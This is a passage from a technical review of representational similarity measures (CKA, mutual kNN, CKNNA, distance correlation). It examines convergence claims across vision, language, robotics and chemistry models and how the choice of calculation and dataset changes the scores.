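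This example assumes that the groups are large enough to contain all ten neighbours. In a small, varied collection, some of an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, and the score then reflects rather coarse similarities. Koepke and colleagues examined this by searching for neighbours among millions of items.

### Choosing neighbours over CKA

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA but found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They noted that Bansal and colleagues had also found CKA unsatisfactory. They argue that CKA's definition of alignment is too strict for their purpose because it takes every pair of items into account, and they suggest that the exact similarity of some pairs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

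That is a reasonable argument for a local score, but they had already seen that CKA did not show the trend clearly. Choosing a score after seeing the results makes the score more likely to support the hypothesis. Their appendix partly addresses this by comparing mutual kNN with several alternatives, including CKA, debiased CKA and SVCCA. Across the 78 vision models, most of the scores were highly correlated. When vision models were compared with language models, the results depended more on the score, and on the task the vision model had been trained for.

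In 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of Wikipedia pairs and the same model families, 204 combinations in all. They calculated how strongly each score correlates with the ranking of the language models by capability. These are the correlations before any calibration:

| Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 |
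| Debiased CKA | 0.65 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 |

Ordinary CKA thus rises with capability as regularly as mutual kNN does, which is hard to reconcile with a "very weak trend". On their project page, Gröger and colleagues describe the trend as consistent across standard metrics, including CKA. Bangachev and colleagues repeat the original remark about CKA and treat the inconsistency between scores as an open question. None of them explains why the two results for ordinary CKA differ. Huh and colleagues don't report the estimator, layers or models used in their first attempts, so we can only consider possible causes.

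The difference may come from the estimator. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) distinguishes versions of CKA by their kernel, HSIC estimator and final scoring step, so "CKA" can refer to different calculations. If Huh and colleagues used the debiased estimator, they would have seen a weaker trend. But a correlation of 0.65 is still far from negligible, so the estimator alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

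The choice of models could matter more, because ordinary CKA rises with width and more capable language models are usually wider. But 49 of the 78 vision models have the same architecture and therefore the same width. Width could not create a trend among those 49, which may be why CKA showed so little trend within a single modality. The shared width doesn't explain a weak trend between vision and language models.

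The first attempts may also have used different layers from Gröger and colleagues, who report the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. If the first attempts used only last layers, they could have missed much of the agreement, because the last layer of some networks matches other models much less well than a middle layer does.

The two findings may also be compatible. A correlation measures how regularly a score rises, not how much. If CKA rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in a straight line with capability, the correlation would be 1, but the line would look almost flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues may have meant that the rise was small.

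Settling the matter would require rerunning the first attempts and recording the estimator, layers and models used. But Gröger and colleagues' shuffling tests suggest that much of the rise in ordinary CKA comes from width and depth. If so, Huh and colleagues were right not to rely on ordinary CKA, though not for the reason they gave.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues also give three reasons to expect convergence that don't depend on the measured scores. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks should also come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would make large networks less likely to use their spare capacity for needlessly complicated solutions of their own.

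These arguments apply better to the information in a representation than to its geometry. The next layer can undo a stretch of the representation, so even a demanding set of tasks does not determine the distances between items. Simplicity or the way training proceeds would have to determine those distances.

The paper's mathematical argument leads to a particular kernel. The argument concerns an idealised world of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together in time.

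1. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. Its answer for a pair depends on the inner product of the two representations.
2. In the best solution, the inner product for observations a and b equals log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.1% of the time, they coincide ten times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is ln 10, or 2.3.
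3. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same ones. The images of two events then occur together exactly as often as the sentences about them, so both pairs have the same PMI.
4. A learner that receives only images and one that receives only sentences therefore arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant.

As an illustration, Huh and colleagues calculated the PMI of colours from how often they appear near each other in small photographs. They arranged the colours so that those with a high PMI were close together, then arranged 20 colour words in the same way using the representations of two language models. The arrangements roughly matched how people perceive similarities between colours. Colour is a favourable case, though, because each colour word corresponds fairly well to something visible.

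The argument implies much more than shared neighbours. Centring removes the constant, so the two learners would have a linear CKA of exactly 1. CKA therefore tests this prediction more directly than mutual kNN does, although Huh and colleagues set it aside as too strict. A rising mutual kNN is equally consistent with convergence to the PMI kernel and with networks that come to share close neighbours but never match in their other similarities.

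Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. No description fully conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models align only as far as the information their inputs share and the capacity of each model allow. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and the longer summaries aligned better with the images. Koepke and colleagues point out that using the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs also means assuming a one-to-one match, since each image has only one caption.

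Huh and colleagues limit the claim in other ways too. They have not seen the same convergence in robotics, where data are scarce and expensive, and they don't expect it of systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure.

The claim that models converge on reality is the hardest to test with a similarity score, because the score compares models only with each other. Huh and colleagues note that developers often want systems that reason like people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Models may also learn from overlapping material on the internet. These shared goals, designs and data could raise the overlap between two models even if neither represented the world more accurately.

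## CKNNA, kernel alignment restricted to shared neighbours, 2024–2026

Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) combines the numerical similarities of CKA with the neighbour lists of mutual kNN. Huh and colleagues introduced it in an appendix to show how those two scores are related. Other researchers have since applied it to image generators, fine-tuned language models and robots, but they have not all calculated it the same way. The same data can score close to 0 or close to 1 depending on the version used.

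### From CKA to CKNNA

The numerator of CKA adds up K̄_ij × L̄_ij over all pairs of items, where K̄ and L̄ are the centred kernels of the two representations. CKNNA keeps only the pairs that are neighbours in both.

1. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in each representation, leaving out i itself.
2. Set α_ij to 1 if item j is on both lists and to 0 otherwise. This table of ones and zeros is called the mask.
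3. Add up the products that the mask lets through: Align(K, L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ α_ij K̄_ij L̄_ij.
4. Normalise as in CKA: CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) × Align(L, L)).

Replacing every product in step 3 with 1 would give the number of shared neighbours, which is nk times the mutual kNN score. CKNNA therefore uses the same pairs as mutual kNN but weights each pair by its similarity in both representations.

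For the six items at k = 2, the mask keeps the seven ordered pairs counted in the overlap of 7/12. Q is a neighbour of P in both representations, but P is not a neighbour of Q in B, so the pair counts in only one direction.

| Pair | Centred similarity in A | Centred similarity in B | Product | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 152.4 | 21.8 | 3,320 | 1 |
| R, S | −0.9 | 51.1 | −45 | 2 |
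| R, T | −2.2 | 24.4 | −54 | 2 |
| S, T | 17.8 | 28.1 | 500 | 2 |

The products add up to 4,120. Applying the same mask to the normalising terms gives a score of 0.29. Mutual kNN counts all seven pairs equally, but here P and Q account for 81% of the total.

R and S are the closest pair in both representations, but they lower the score because they lie on opposite sides of the mean in A, which makes their centred inner product slightly negative. A centred inner product measures how far two items lie from the mean in the same direction, not how close they are to each other. CKNNA therefore gives most weight to neighbours far from the mean, although scaling all vectors to the same length makes the weights more even.

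The mask protects the score from some outliers. The outlier V raises linear CKA from 0.07 to 0.87 but lowers CKNNA only from 0.29 to 0.25. However, V also shifts the mean, so most of the new CKNNA score comes from R, S and T instead of P and Q.

### How the score changes with k

| k | Mutual kNN | CKNNA, one mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
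| 5 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

At k = 1, only R and S remain, and their similarities have opposite signs. The score is −1 even though each is the other's nearest neighbour in both representations.

At k = n − 1, the mask includes every pair of different items but still excludes each item's similarity to itself, which lies on the diagonal of the kernel matrix. CKNNA therefore does not quite become CKA, although Huh and colleagues write that it does, as does *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), which proposes a method for aligning vision and language models. For the six items, CKNNA at this k is −0.19 and ordinary CKA is 0.07. The gap can also be large with many items, because the diagonal gives unrelated wide representations a high CKA.

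Huh and colleagues used CKNNA to test how the choice of k affects their evidence for convergence. With 1,024 images and captions, alignment between vision and language models rose more clearly with language-model quality when k was small. They divided the scores for each k by their standard deviation, so the comparison shows how clear the trend is at each k but not how large the scores are.

Other results depend less on k. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that CKNNA rose steadily with k but the order of the models barely changed. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) found that text encoders that were better at recognising altered versions of the same text also matched image encoders better, at all four values of k tested and on two collections of captioned images.

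A comparison between models can therefore still hold when k changes, even if the scores change. Keeping k fixed isn't enough to make scores comparable when the number of items differs, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the pairs that CKNNA selects depend on k as a share of the number of items, as with neighbour overlap.

### Different calculations under one name

The published versions differ mainly in three ways. One is the mask in the normalising terms. Align(K, K) compares a representation with itself, so its mask could contain either the neighbours shared with the other representation or all the neighbours in K. Huh and colleagues' formula doesn't specify which. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) explicitly uses one shared mask in all three terms. The code that Huh and colleagues released uses a separate mask for each term, as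 *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains.

With one mask, neighbours that the representations don't share have no effect at all. The score is the cosine between two lists of similarities, and both lists cover only the shared pairs. With separate masks, unshared neighbours enlarge the denominator and lower the score. If centring comes before masking, the two versions are related by

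separate-mask score = one-mask score × √(s_A × s_B),

where s_A is the sum of squared similarities over the shared pairs in A, divided by the same sum over all neighbour pairs in A, and s_B is the equivalent for B. For the six items, these shares are 39% and 53%, which reduces the score from 0.29 to 0.13.

The difference is much larger for unrelated representations. Suppose k is 10 and 1,000 items have random vectors of equal length with many coordinates, drawn separately for A and B.

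1. Each representation has 10,000 ordered neighbour pairs. About 100 of them occur in both by chance.
2. An item's ten nearest neighbours are the top 1% of its similarities. If the similarities are roughly normal, those ten average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and vary little.
3. With one mask, the score is the cosine between two lists of about 100 positive numbers of similar size. It comes to about 0.99.
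4. With separate masks, the numerator still covers 100 pairs, but each normalising term covers 10,000. The score is about 0.01, the same as the chance level of mutual kNN.

The one-mask score can be almost perfect when two representations share hardly any neighbours, so it is of little use for showing that they do share them. Gröger and colleagues note that the chance level of neighbour-based scores, including CKNNA, depends on k rather than layer width. This is an advantage over ordinary CKA, but it doesn't guarantee a low chance level in every version of CKNNA.

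The papers also differ in whether they centre the kernels before or after masking. *Escaping Plato's Cave* centres first. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* masks the raw kernels, then computes HSIC, which does the centring. Most entries are then zeros that mean "not a shared neighbour", but the centring treats them as real similarities of zero.

Centring the kernels before masking can mean either subtracting only the row means or centring fully. Huh and colleagues' formula subtracts only the row means. This is enough for the trace formula of HSIC, where subtracting row means from both kernels has the same effect as full centring, but it is not enough once a mask selects individual entries.

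The choice of HSIC estimator also matters when masking comes first. Huh and colleagues' code uses the unbiased estimator from debiased CKA, so at k = n − 1 it gives debiased CKA exactly. The table shows how these choices affect the score for the six items at k = 2, with neighbours chosen by distance and inner products as similarities.

| Calculation | One mask | Separate masks |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract row means, then mask | 0.58 | 0.12 |
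| Centre fully, then mask | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mask, then biased HSIC | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mask, then unbiased HSIC | 0.92 | 0.04 |

Using only six items exaggerates some of these differences. With thousands of items and a small k, a masked kernel is almost all zeros, so centring it after masking changes little. The choice between one mask and separate masks matters however many items there are.

In the code, the main term of CKNNA's HSIC estimator multiplies the entry from i to j in one kernel by the entry from j to i in the other. Because the masks are directional, a pair contributes to this term only if each item is a shared neighbour of the other, a requirement that the usual description of CKNNA does not suggest. P and Q, which dominate the first calculation, drop out of this term. Items on the edge of a dataset will tend to count for less because they are rarely neighbours of other items.

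Rahimi and Marcel (2026), in *ScoreMix*, use the name CKNNA for a score that has no mask and no k. For each item i, they give item j the weight exp(c_ij/τ), where c_ij is the cosine similarity and τ is a temperature, and scale the weights to add up to 1. They then centre the two tables of weights and take the cosine between them. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the closest neighbours, and a larger one spreads it out. Because each item's weights have the same total, vectors far from the mean have no special influence.

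They wanted to choose which people's faces to blend when generating training images for face recognition. They compared the vectors that specify which person the generator draws with the vectors a recognition network had learned for the same people, and found little alignment. Blending people whose vectors were far apart in the recognition network helped most, while distance between the generator's vectors made little difference to the benefit.

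Two CKNNA values can be compared only if both papers specify the whole calculation: the items and their number, k, the layer, any pooling or scaling of the vectors, how neighbours were chosen, the kernel, the order of masking and centring, the masks in the normalising terms, and the HSIC estimator. If the scores measure resemblance to a reference model, both papers must also use the same one. A score for shuffled pairs would show whether the chance level is nearer 0.01 or 0.99.

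### Image generators and DINOv2

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu et al., 2024) introduced REPA, a training method that makes the internal representations of a diffusion transformer resemble those of the image encoder DINOv2. During training, REPA compares the transformer's early-layer representation of each patch in a noisy image with DINOv2's representation of the same patch in the clean image.

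Shi and colleagues used CKNNA, with k = 10 and 10,000 images, to measure how closely diffusion transformers resemble DINOv2. They reported that the score rose with model size and with training, even without REPA. This result is more informative about convergence because those models were not trained to imitate DINOv2. After training with REPA, a higher score mainly confirms that the method worked as intended.

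Other work on image generation has adopted the same set-up. *Efficient Generative Model Training via Embedded Representation Warmup* (2025) also uses k = 10 and 10,000 images, from the ImageNet validation set. It justifies the small k by citing Huh and colleagues' finding that alignment is clearer when k is small. That finding is a reason to expect a visible trend, but it doesn't show that ten neighbours are the right number for judging a generator.

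REPA itself clearly improves generation. This is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. In results compiled in *VFM-VAE* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion transformer called SiT had an FID of 8.61 after 1,400 passes through the training images, but reached 7.90 after only 80 passes with REPA.

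This is evidence that imitating DINOv2 helps, but not that CKNNA measures the part of the resemblance that matters. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of 27 encoders as targets for REPA. In that comparison, the quality of the generated images depended far more on how similar the patches within an image were to one another than on how well the encoder supported classification. When CKNNA is computed with whole images as items, it compares images with one another, so it could miss this structure within each image.

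### Image tokenisers

Most diffusion models work on compressed images. A tokeniser turns each image into a smaller array of numbers and converts the diffusion model's output back into pixels. Bi and colleagues compared three tokenisers. SD-VAE is a standard one, VA-VAE was trained to imitate the image encoder DINOv2, and their own VFM-VAE contains a different image encoder, SigLIP2, whose weights stay fixed.

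They also calculated the average CKNNA after adding noise to the images, rescaling them or rotating them. A good representation of what an image shows should stay much the same after such changes.

| Tokeniser | CKNNA | Average with altered images | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.004 | 0.005 | 7.13 |
| VA-VAE | 0.202 | 0.135 | 5.14 |
| VFM-VAE | 0.188 | 0.191 | 3.80 |

VA-VAE had a slightly higher CKNNA than VFM-VAE but produced worse images. Averaging CKNNA over altered images ranked the three tokenisers in the same order as FID. Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary CKNNA can miss how fragile a representation is.

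The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because the scores use different reference models. Bi and colleagues compared SD-VAE and VA-VAE with DINOv2, but compared VFM-VAE with SigLIP2, the encoder that VFM-VAE contains. They acknowledge that the scores are relative to the reference model. VA-VAE's fall from 0.202 to 0.135 is still informative, since both values use the same reference, but it is unclear whether VFM-VAE's 0.191 is better than VA-VAE's 0.135. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each tokeniser's output, which requires no reference model, put the tokenisers in the same order as FID, at 8.0%, 31.9% and 43.2%.

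Bi and colleagues then measured CKNNA at each layer of diffusion models trained with these tokenisers. It peaked at 0.52 with VFM-VAE, which is high here, since they report 0.50 between SigLIP2 and a very large version of DINOv2.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

CKNNA can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied why language models lose old abilities when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5, a small language model with three billion parameters, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. At similar accuracy on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

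To see whether the model had changed internally, they compared its representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. CKNNA with the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The paragraphs were unrelated to the new task, so the lower score suggests that supervised fine-tuning altered representations well beyond that task.

It is harder to tell how many neighbours changed. Their description of the comparison gives neither k nor the number of paragraphs. Their formula centres first and uses one mask, which would normally produce high scores even for unrelated representations if the vectors have similar lengths. A score as low as 0.56 could mean that vector lengths were very uneven, or that the calculation used separate masks, as Huh and colleagues' code does. With separate masks, 0.56 would be closer to the share of neighbours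 the model kept.

The difference in CKNNA fits the difference in forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not find that representational change predicted forgetting well. They tested possible predictors by teaching a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and measuring how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The size of the change in the network's activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in its output probabilities on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, explained 96%.

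That experiment used a distance to measure activation change, so it doesn't test CKNNA directly. But the same amount of representational change could go with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. In this study, CKNNA describes a difference between two models, but their outputs are a better guide to what the models have lost.

### Predicting the success of robots

Xie and colleagues tested whether a variant of CKNNA can predict how well a model will control a robot. Trying out a robot policy (the model that chooses the robot's movements) is slow and expensive, so a score that needs only recorded data would help researchers decide which models to try first.

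Their items are recorded episodes in which a person operated a robot arm. One representation is the model's averaged vector for a camera image and an instruction, and the other is the path of the robot's hand over the following steps. They compared paths with dynamic time warping, which can match similar movements made at different speeds. The score, S², is high if episodes that the model represents as similar also involve similar movements.

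S² follows Huh and colleagues' code, with separate masks and k = 10, but it uses numerical similarities only on the model's side. On the movement side, it gives every neighbour a similarity of 1, so the result is partly a kernel score and partly a neighbour count.

| Models | Number | Correlation of S² with success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision-language-action models, in simulation | 12 | 0.72 |
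| Vision-language models before robot training | 8 | 0.68 |
| World action models, which build on video generators | 6 | 0.72 |
| Policies on real robots | 5 | 0.83 |

The second row comes closest to a prediction, because Xie and colleagues calculated S² before the models had any robot training and compared it with the success of the policies later built from them. All eight models had the same training afterwards, so differences in training method can't explain the correlation. The models' scores on answering questions about images correlated at −0.15 with success, so S² would have been a much better way to choose among them. However, the sample is only eight models, and the one-tailed p-value is 0.031.

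The result for real robots is less certain. It comes from comparing the model with 110 steps of movement, a length Xie and colleagues call exploratory. At seven steps, the length they had specified in advance, the correlation was 0.43, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.24. For the 12 vision-language-action models, the correlation stayed above 0.6 at all ten lengths they tried. But many of those models are related, and removing the largest family, which has five models, reduced the correlation from 0.72 to 0.53.

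The 12 models all scored very low, between 0.017 and 0.036 on 6,000 episodes with seven steps of movement. Most episodes that a model represents similarly therefore involve different movements, and success correlates with small differences between low scores. The model with the lowest score succeeded in 47.9% of trials, more often than four of the models that scored higher.

Further tests with 14 image encoders suggest that S² is more useful when policies learn from few demonstrations. Earlier researchers had kept each encoder fixed and trained a policy on top of it. S² had a correlation of 0.68 with success when there was only one demonstration per task in most of the simulated environments. The correlation fell to 0.24 with the largest number of demonstrations, probably because a policy with enough examples can make up for a poor representation. There was no positive correlation when policies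 learned from task rewards instead.

Xie and colleagues recommend using S² to choose which models to test, with the robot trial as the final step. They have not yet shown that training a model to raise its S² would make it a better robot controller.

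## How the choice of dataset changes the scores, 2024–2026

A similarity score measures how alike two networks represent a particular set of inputs. In an example from *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, two vision models might arrange pictures of raccoons in nearly the same way but pictures of sunflowers quite differently. How similar the models are therefore depends on which pictures are used to compare them.

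The six items show why. In every row below, B is the absolute value of A, and only the choice of items changes.

| Items | Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| S, T, U | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All six | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| P, Q, T, U | 0.00 | 0.11 |

S, T and U all lie on the positive side of the fold, where B is an exact copy of A. Anyone who tested only these three would conclude that the two representations are identical. Without R and S, the items closest to the fold, no remaining item has the same nearest neighbour in A and B. A and B differ in whether they record a number's sign, so the difference can show up only in a dataset that contains numbers of both signs.

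### How well one dataset predicts another

The same study measured how far scores carry over between real datasets by comparing 64 vision models on 23 image collections. These included general photographs, photographs of single subjects such as flowers or aircraft, satellite images and medical images. Fourteen of the models had learned to match images with text, 30 had learned to classify labelled images, and the other 20 were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from images alone.

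1. For one dataset, they computed linear CKA for every pair of models. With 64 models, this gives a list of 2,016 scores.
2. They did the same for a second dataset.
3. They correlated the two lists. A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.
4. They repeated this for all 253 pairs of datasets.

The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring them shows that the scores on one dataset typically account for a little more than half of the variation in the scores on another. The correlation also ignores the general level of the scores. It would be 1 even if every pair of models scored exactly 0.2 lower on the second dataset. It therefore measures how well the ranking of model pairs carries over, and the scores themselves may carry over much less well. For example, models trained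 on labels were very similar to one another on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet.

Rankings carried over best between collections of general photographs. Aircraft, retinal photographs and images of tissue gave rankings that matched few of the others.

The training objective mattered more than architecture or model size. Similarity rankings were most consistent across datasets for pairs of self-supervised models, and least consistent for pairs of one image-text model and one label-trained model. The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to the categories seen in training, which makes it less predictable on images from other categories.

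The difference could also come from how they measured consistency, since differences between scores are easier to preserve when the scores are spread out. The self-supervised models ranged from early methods, which solved jigsaw puzzles or guessed how far an image had been rotated, to DINOv2, so their similarities to one another probably varied widely. The image-text models were all very similar, so small changes could reorder their similarity scores. The researchers mention the variety of self-supervised methods as a possible reason for their result.

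The models' training data also varied with their objective. All the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, learned from labels, and no image-text model trained on either version. The researchers repeated the analysis with six reference models that combined each of the three objectives with two architectures. Self-supervised models again had the most consistent similarities, but this check doesn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

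They tested the effect of training data separately with four older architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on photographs of places. The models trained on places kept their ranking better, but four models form only six pairs, so these correlations are unreliable.

The choice of score also made some difference. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, which emphasises close neighbours, the objective was still the main factor, but pairs of label-trained models were more consistent than pairs of image-text models, the reverse of the result with linear CKA.

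### Accurate models that differ

Huh and colleagues had found that more capable vision models have more similar representations. The researchers tested whether this holds on every dataset by comparing the CKA of each pair of models with the difference in their accuracy.

On most single-subject datasets, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy also had similar representations, and no two accurate models had very different ones. This relationship was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA.

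They suggest that a network has more ways to classify varied photographs correctly. It could recognise a boat by its shape or by the surrounding water, but it has fewer options for telling one kind of flower from another. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much context the images provide, and many of the models had been trained on ImageNet. Two models can also have similar accuracy because both are poor. Even so, the pairs of models that were accurate but dissimilar on ImageNet show that good models need not be alike on every dataset.

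### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, from December 2025, extends the question to chemistry and biology. Most of its 59 models predict the energy of a structure and the forces within it from the positions of its atoms. Others read molecules written as text in SMILES notation, or work with proteins. The rest are general language models.

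The researchers drew 50,000 structures from each of five datasets. OMat24 and sAlex contain inorganic materials, QM9 contains small molecules, OMol25 contains larger and more varied molecules, and RCSB contains proteins. They took each model's vectors from the last layer before the output and, where a model produced one vector per atom, averaged them over the atoms. Their main score was CKNNA (CKA restricted to shared neighbours) with k = 25 neighbours, or 0.05% of the structures. They also used information imbalance and a global score called distance correlation.

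1. Make a table of the Euclidean distances between all items in each representation.
2. Centre both tables as in CKA.
3. Take the cosine between the two centred tables.

Distance correlation is CKA with distances in place of similarities. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, who introduced it in 2007, also take the square root. The score equals 1 only if one representation is a rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled copy of the other. Unlike linear CKA, distance correlation can detect any kind of dependence if there are enough items.

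For the six items, the cosine is 0.47, far above the linear CKA of 0.07. But shuffling the pairs gives 0.41 on average, so the fold adds very little to the score. Distance correlation has the same small-sample bias as ordinary CKA, and for the same reason. Every item is at distance 0 from itself, and centring turns these zeros into large entries on the diagonal of both tables.

On the small molecules in QM9, models that use atomic positions agreed strongly with one another, as did models that read text, but agreement between the two kinds was lower. The researchers point out that it still exceeded the highest agreement reported between vision and language models. However, the best-known figure for those, 0.16, is a mutual kNN score from 1,024 images. The QM9 result uses a different score, k and dataset, so the comparison is not very informative. The agreement between models of protein sequence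 and models of protein structure was nearly twice the best value between text and atomic positions for small molecules.

The format of the input can also change the scores. Language models' representations agreed well with those of the chemistry models when the language models received molecules in SMILES notation, but were close to noise when they received the same molecules as lists of atomic coordinates.

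### Familiar materials and unfamiliar molecules

Many of the models that use atomic positions had trained on OMat24, but few had trained on OMol25. Comparing the two datasets therefore shows how the scores change when models process data unlike their training data.

| | OMat24, familiar | OMol25, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |
| Distance correlation | Lower | Higher |
| Information imbalance | Spread out, high for many pairs | Mostly low in both directions |
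| Models that resemble each other share | Training data | Architecture |

On OMat24, accurate models had representations similar to one another's, while weak models' representations resembled hardly any others. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to EqV2 models trained on the same data than to another eSEN model trained on a different collection of materials. The researchers conclude that each weak model learns a different poor solution.

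On OMol25, almost all the models did badly, but they predicted one another's neighbourhoods well and grouped by architecture. The researchers conclude that the models default to representing what their architectures make easy, and that they all miss much of the same information.

Outside the training data, however, architecture does not always determine which models have similar representations. Some designs guarantee that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. The Orb V3 models have no such guarantee, but one variant was trained with a penalty for predicted forces that did not rotate with the molecule. On QM9, this variant's representations closely resembled those of the models with the guarantee, while those of a variant trained without the penalty did not. The two variants also calculate forces differently, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

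### Fewer shared neighbours, better mutual prediction

CKNNA was lower on OMol25, while information imbalance showed closer agreement. Two artificial cases with 50,000 items show how these seemingly contradictory results can both occur.

In the first case, two representations share 30% of each item's 25 nearest neighbours, and the remaining neighbours in one have random ranks in the other. Information imbalance is then about 0.70, because 70% of the time an item's nearest neighbour in one representation has a random rank in the other.

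In the second, both representations sort the items into the same 20 clusters of 2,500, but the order within each cluster is unrelated. Information imbalance is about 0.05, which is 1 divided by the number of clusters, as in the earlier example with ten clusters, but the two representations share only 25 in 2,500, or 1%, of their nearest neighbours.

| | Neighbour overlap, k = 25 | Information imbalance |
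|---|---|---|
| Some exact neighbours shared, the rest random | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Same clusters, random order within them | 0.01 | 0.05 |

CKNNA with separate masks would be close to the overlap in both cases if all vectors had the same length and neighbours were about equally similar. CKNNA is therefore lower in the second case than in the first, while information imbalance is better.

Something like the second case may explain the results for OMol25, which includes organic molecules, biological molecules, electrolytes and metal compounds. Two networks that encoded little more than a molecule's size and elements would sort these into much the same broad groups, and both could still miss the details that determine a molecule's energy. Testing untrained copies of each architecture on OMol25 would help check this. If their representations also predicted one another's neighbourhoods, the agreement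 would come largely from the molecules themselves, as it seemed to for the very wide image classifiers that Umar and colleagues studied.

The evidence that these representations are poor comes from the models' errors, not from the similarity scores. The researchers plotted one Orb V3 model's energy errors for 150,000 structures from each dataset, and the errors were larger on OMol25. The energies in the two datasets were calculated with different quantum-mechanical methods, which could explain part of the difference. But if the models are as inaccurate on OMol25 as the researchers report, they mostly agree closely on an inadequate description of its structures.

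### Is the shared representation universal?

The study concludes that models of matter are converging to a universal representation but have not reached one yet. The main evidence is that more accurate models have representations more similar to the best model's. On OMat24, models with lower errors in predicting energy had higher CKNNA with UMA Medium, the most accurate model. On QM9, distance correlation with the most accurate model followed the same pattern.

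The most accurate model on QM9 was a version of Orb V3, not UMA. Trends towards two different models are evidence of convergence on a single representation only if those two models also represent the data in closely similar ways on both datasets.

Shared training data could be a simpler explanation for the trend on OMat24. UMA was trained on OMat24, and other models trained on it would probably both predict its energies well and resemble UMA. The study also found that models group by training data on familiar materials, which supports this explanation. In addition, the models were all trained to predict energy, and the vectors came from just before the output, so the vectors of accurate models should share at least information about energy. Separating these causes would require comparing accurate and inaccurate models trained on the same data.

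MACE-OFF is an exception to the trend on QM9. It predicted energies well, but its representations bore little resemblance to those of the other accurate models. Orb V3 does much better on a more varied test, so the researchers think MACE-OFF has learned a solution that works only for molecules like those in QM9. That may be right, but MACE-OFF was trained on molecules and most of the others on materials, so it may differ because it learned from different data. If agreement between accurate models counts as evidence for convergence, but an accurate model that disagrees is dismissed as flawed, no result could count against the hypothesis. The QM9 trend also comes from only 1,000 structures, few enough for the small-sample bias of distance correlation to matter.

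The researchers also treat the stable ranking of model pairs across values of k as a sign that their CKNNA results apply globally. They checked the ranking's stability only on sAlex, which is similar to the data many of the models had trained on, and their largest k, 2,500, covers only 5% of the structures. On OMol25, local and global scores moved in opposite directions, so the ranking may not be stable on other datasets. Information imbalance was less stable and showed less agreement when they used more neighbours.

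A third argument is that most models had a similar intrinsic dimension on a given dataset, about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25. But two representations with the same intrinsic dimension can still arrange the data differently, just as the surface of a sphere and a flat sheet are both two-dimensional but have different shapes.

The results support the narrower conclusion that, on familiar materials, models that predict energy better also agree more about which structures are alike. A claim about reality needs a standard outside the models. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues suggest astronomy for this purpose in *The Platonic Universe*, because astronomers already describe galaxies by physical parameters that can be used to check a model's representation.

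### Training objectives in medical imaging

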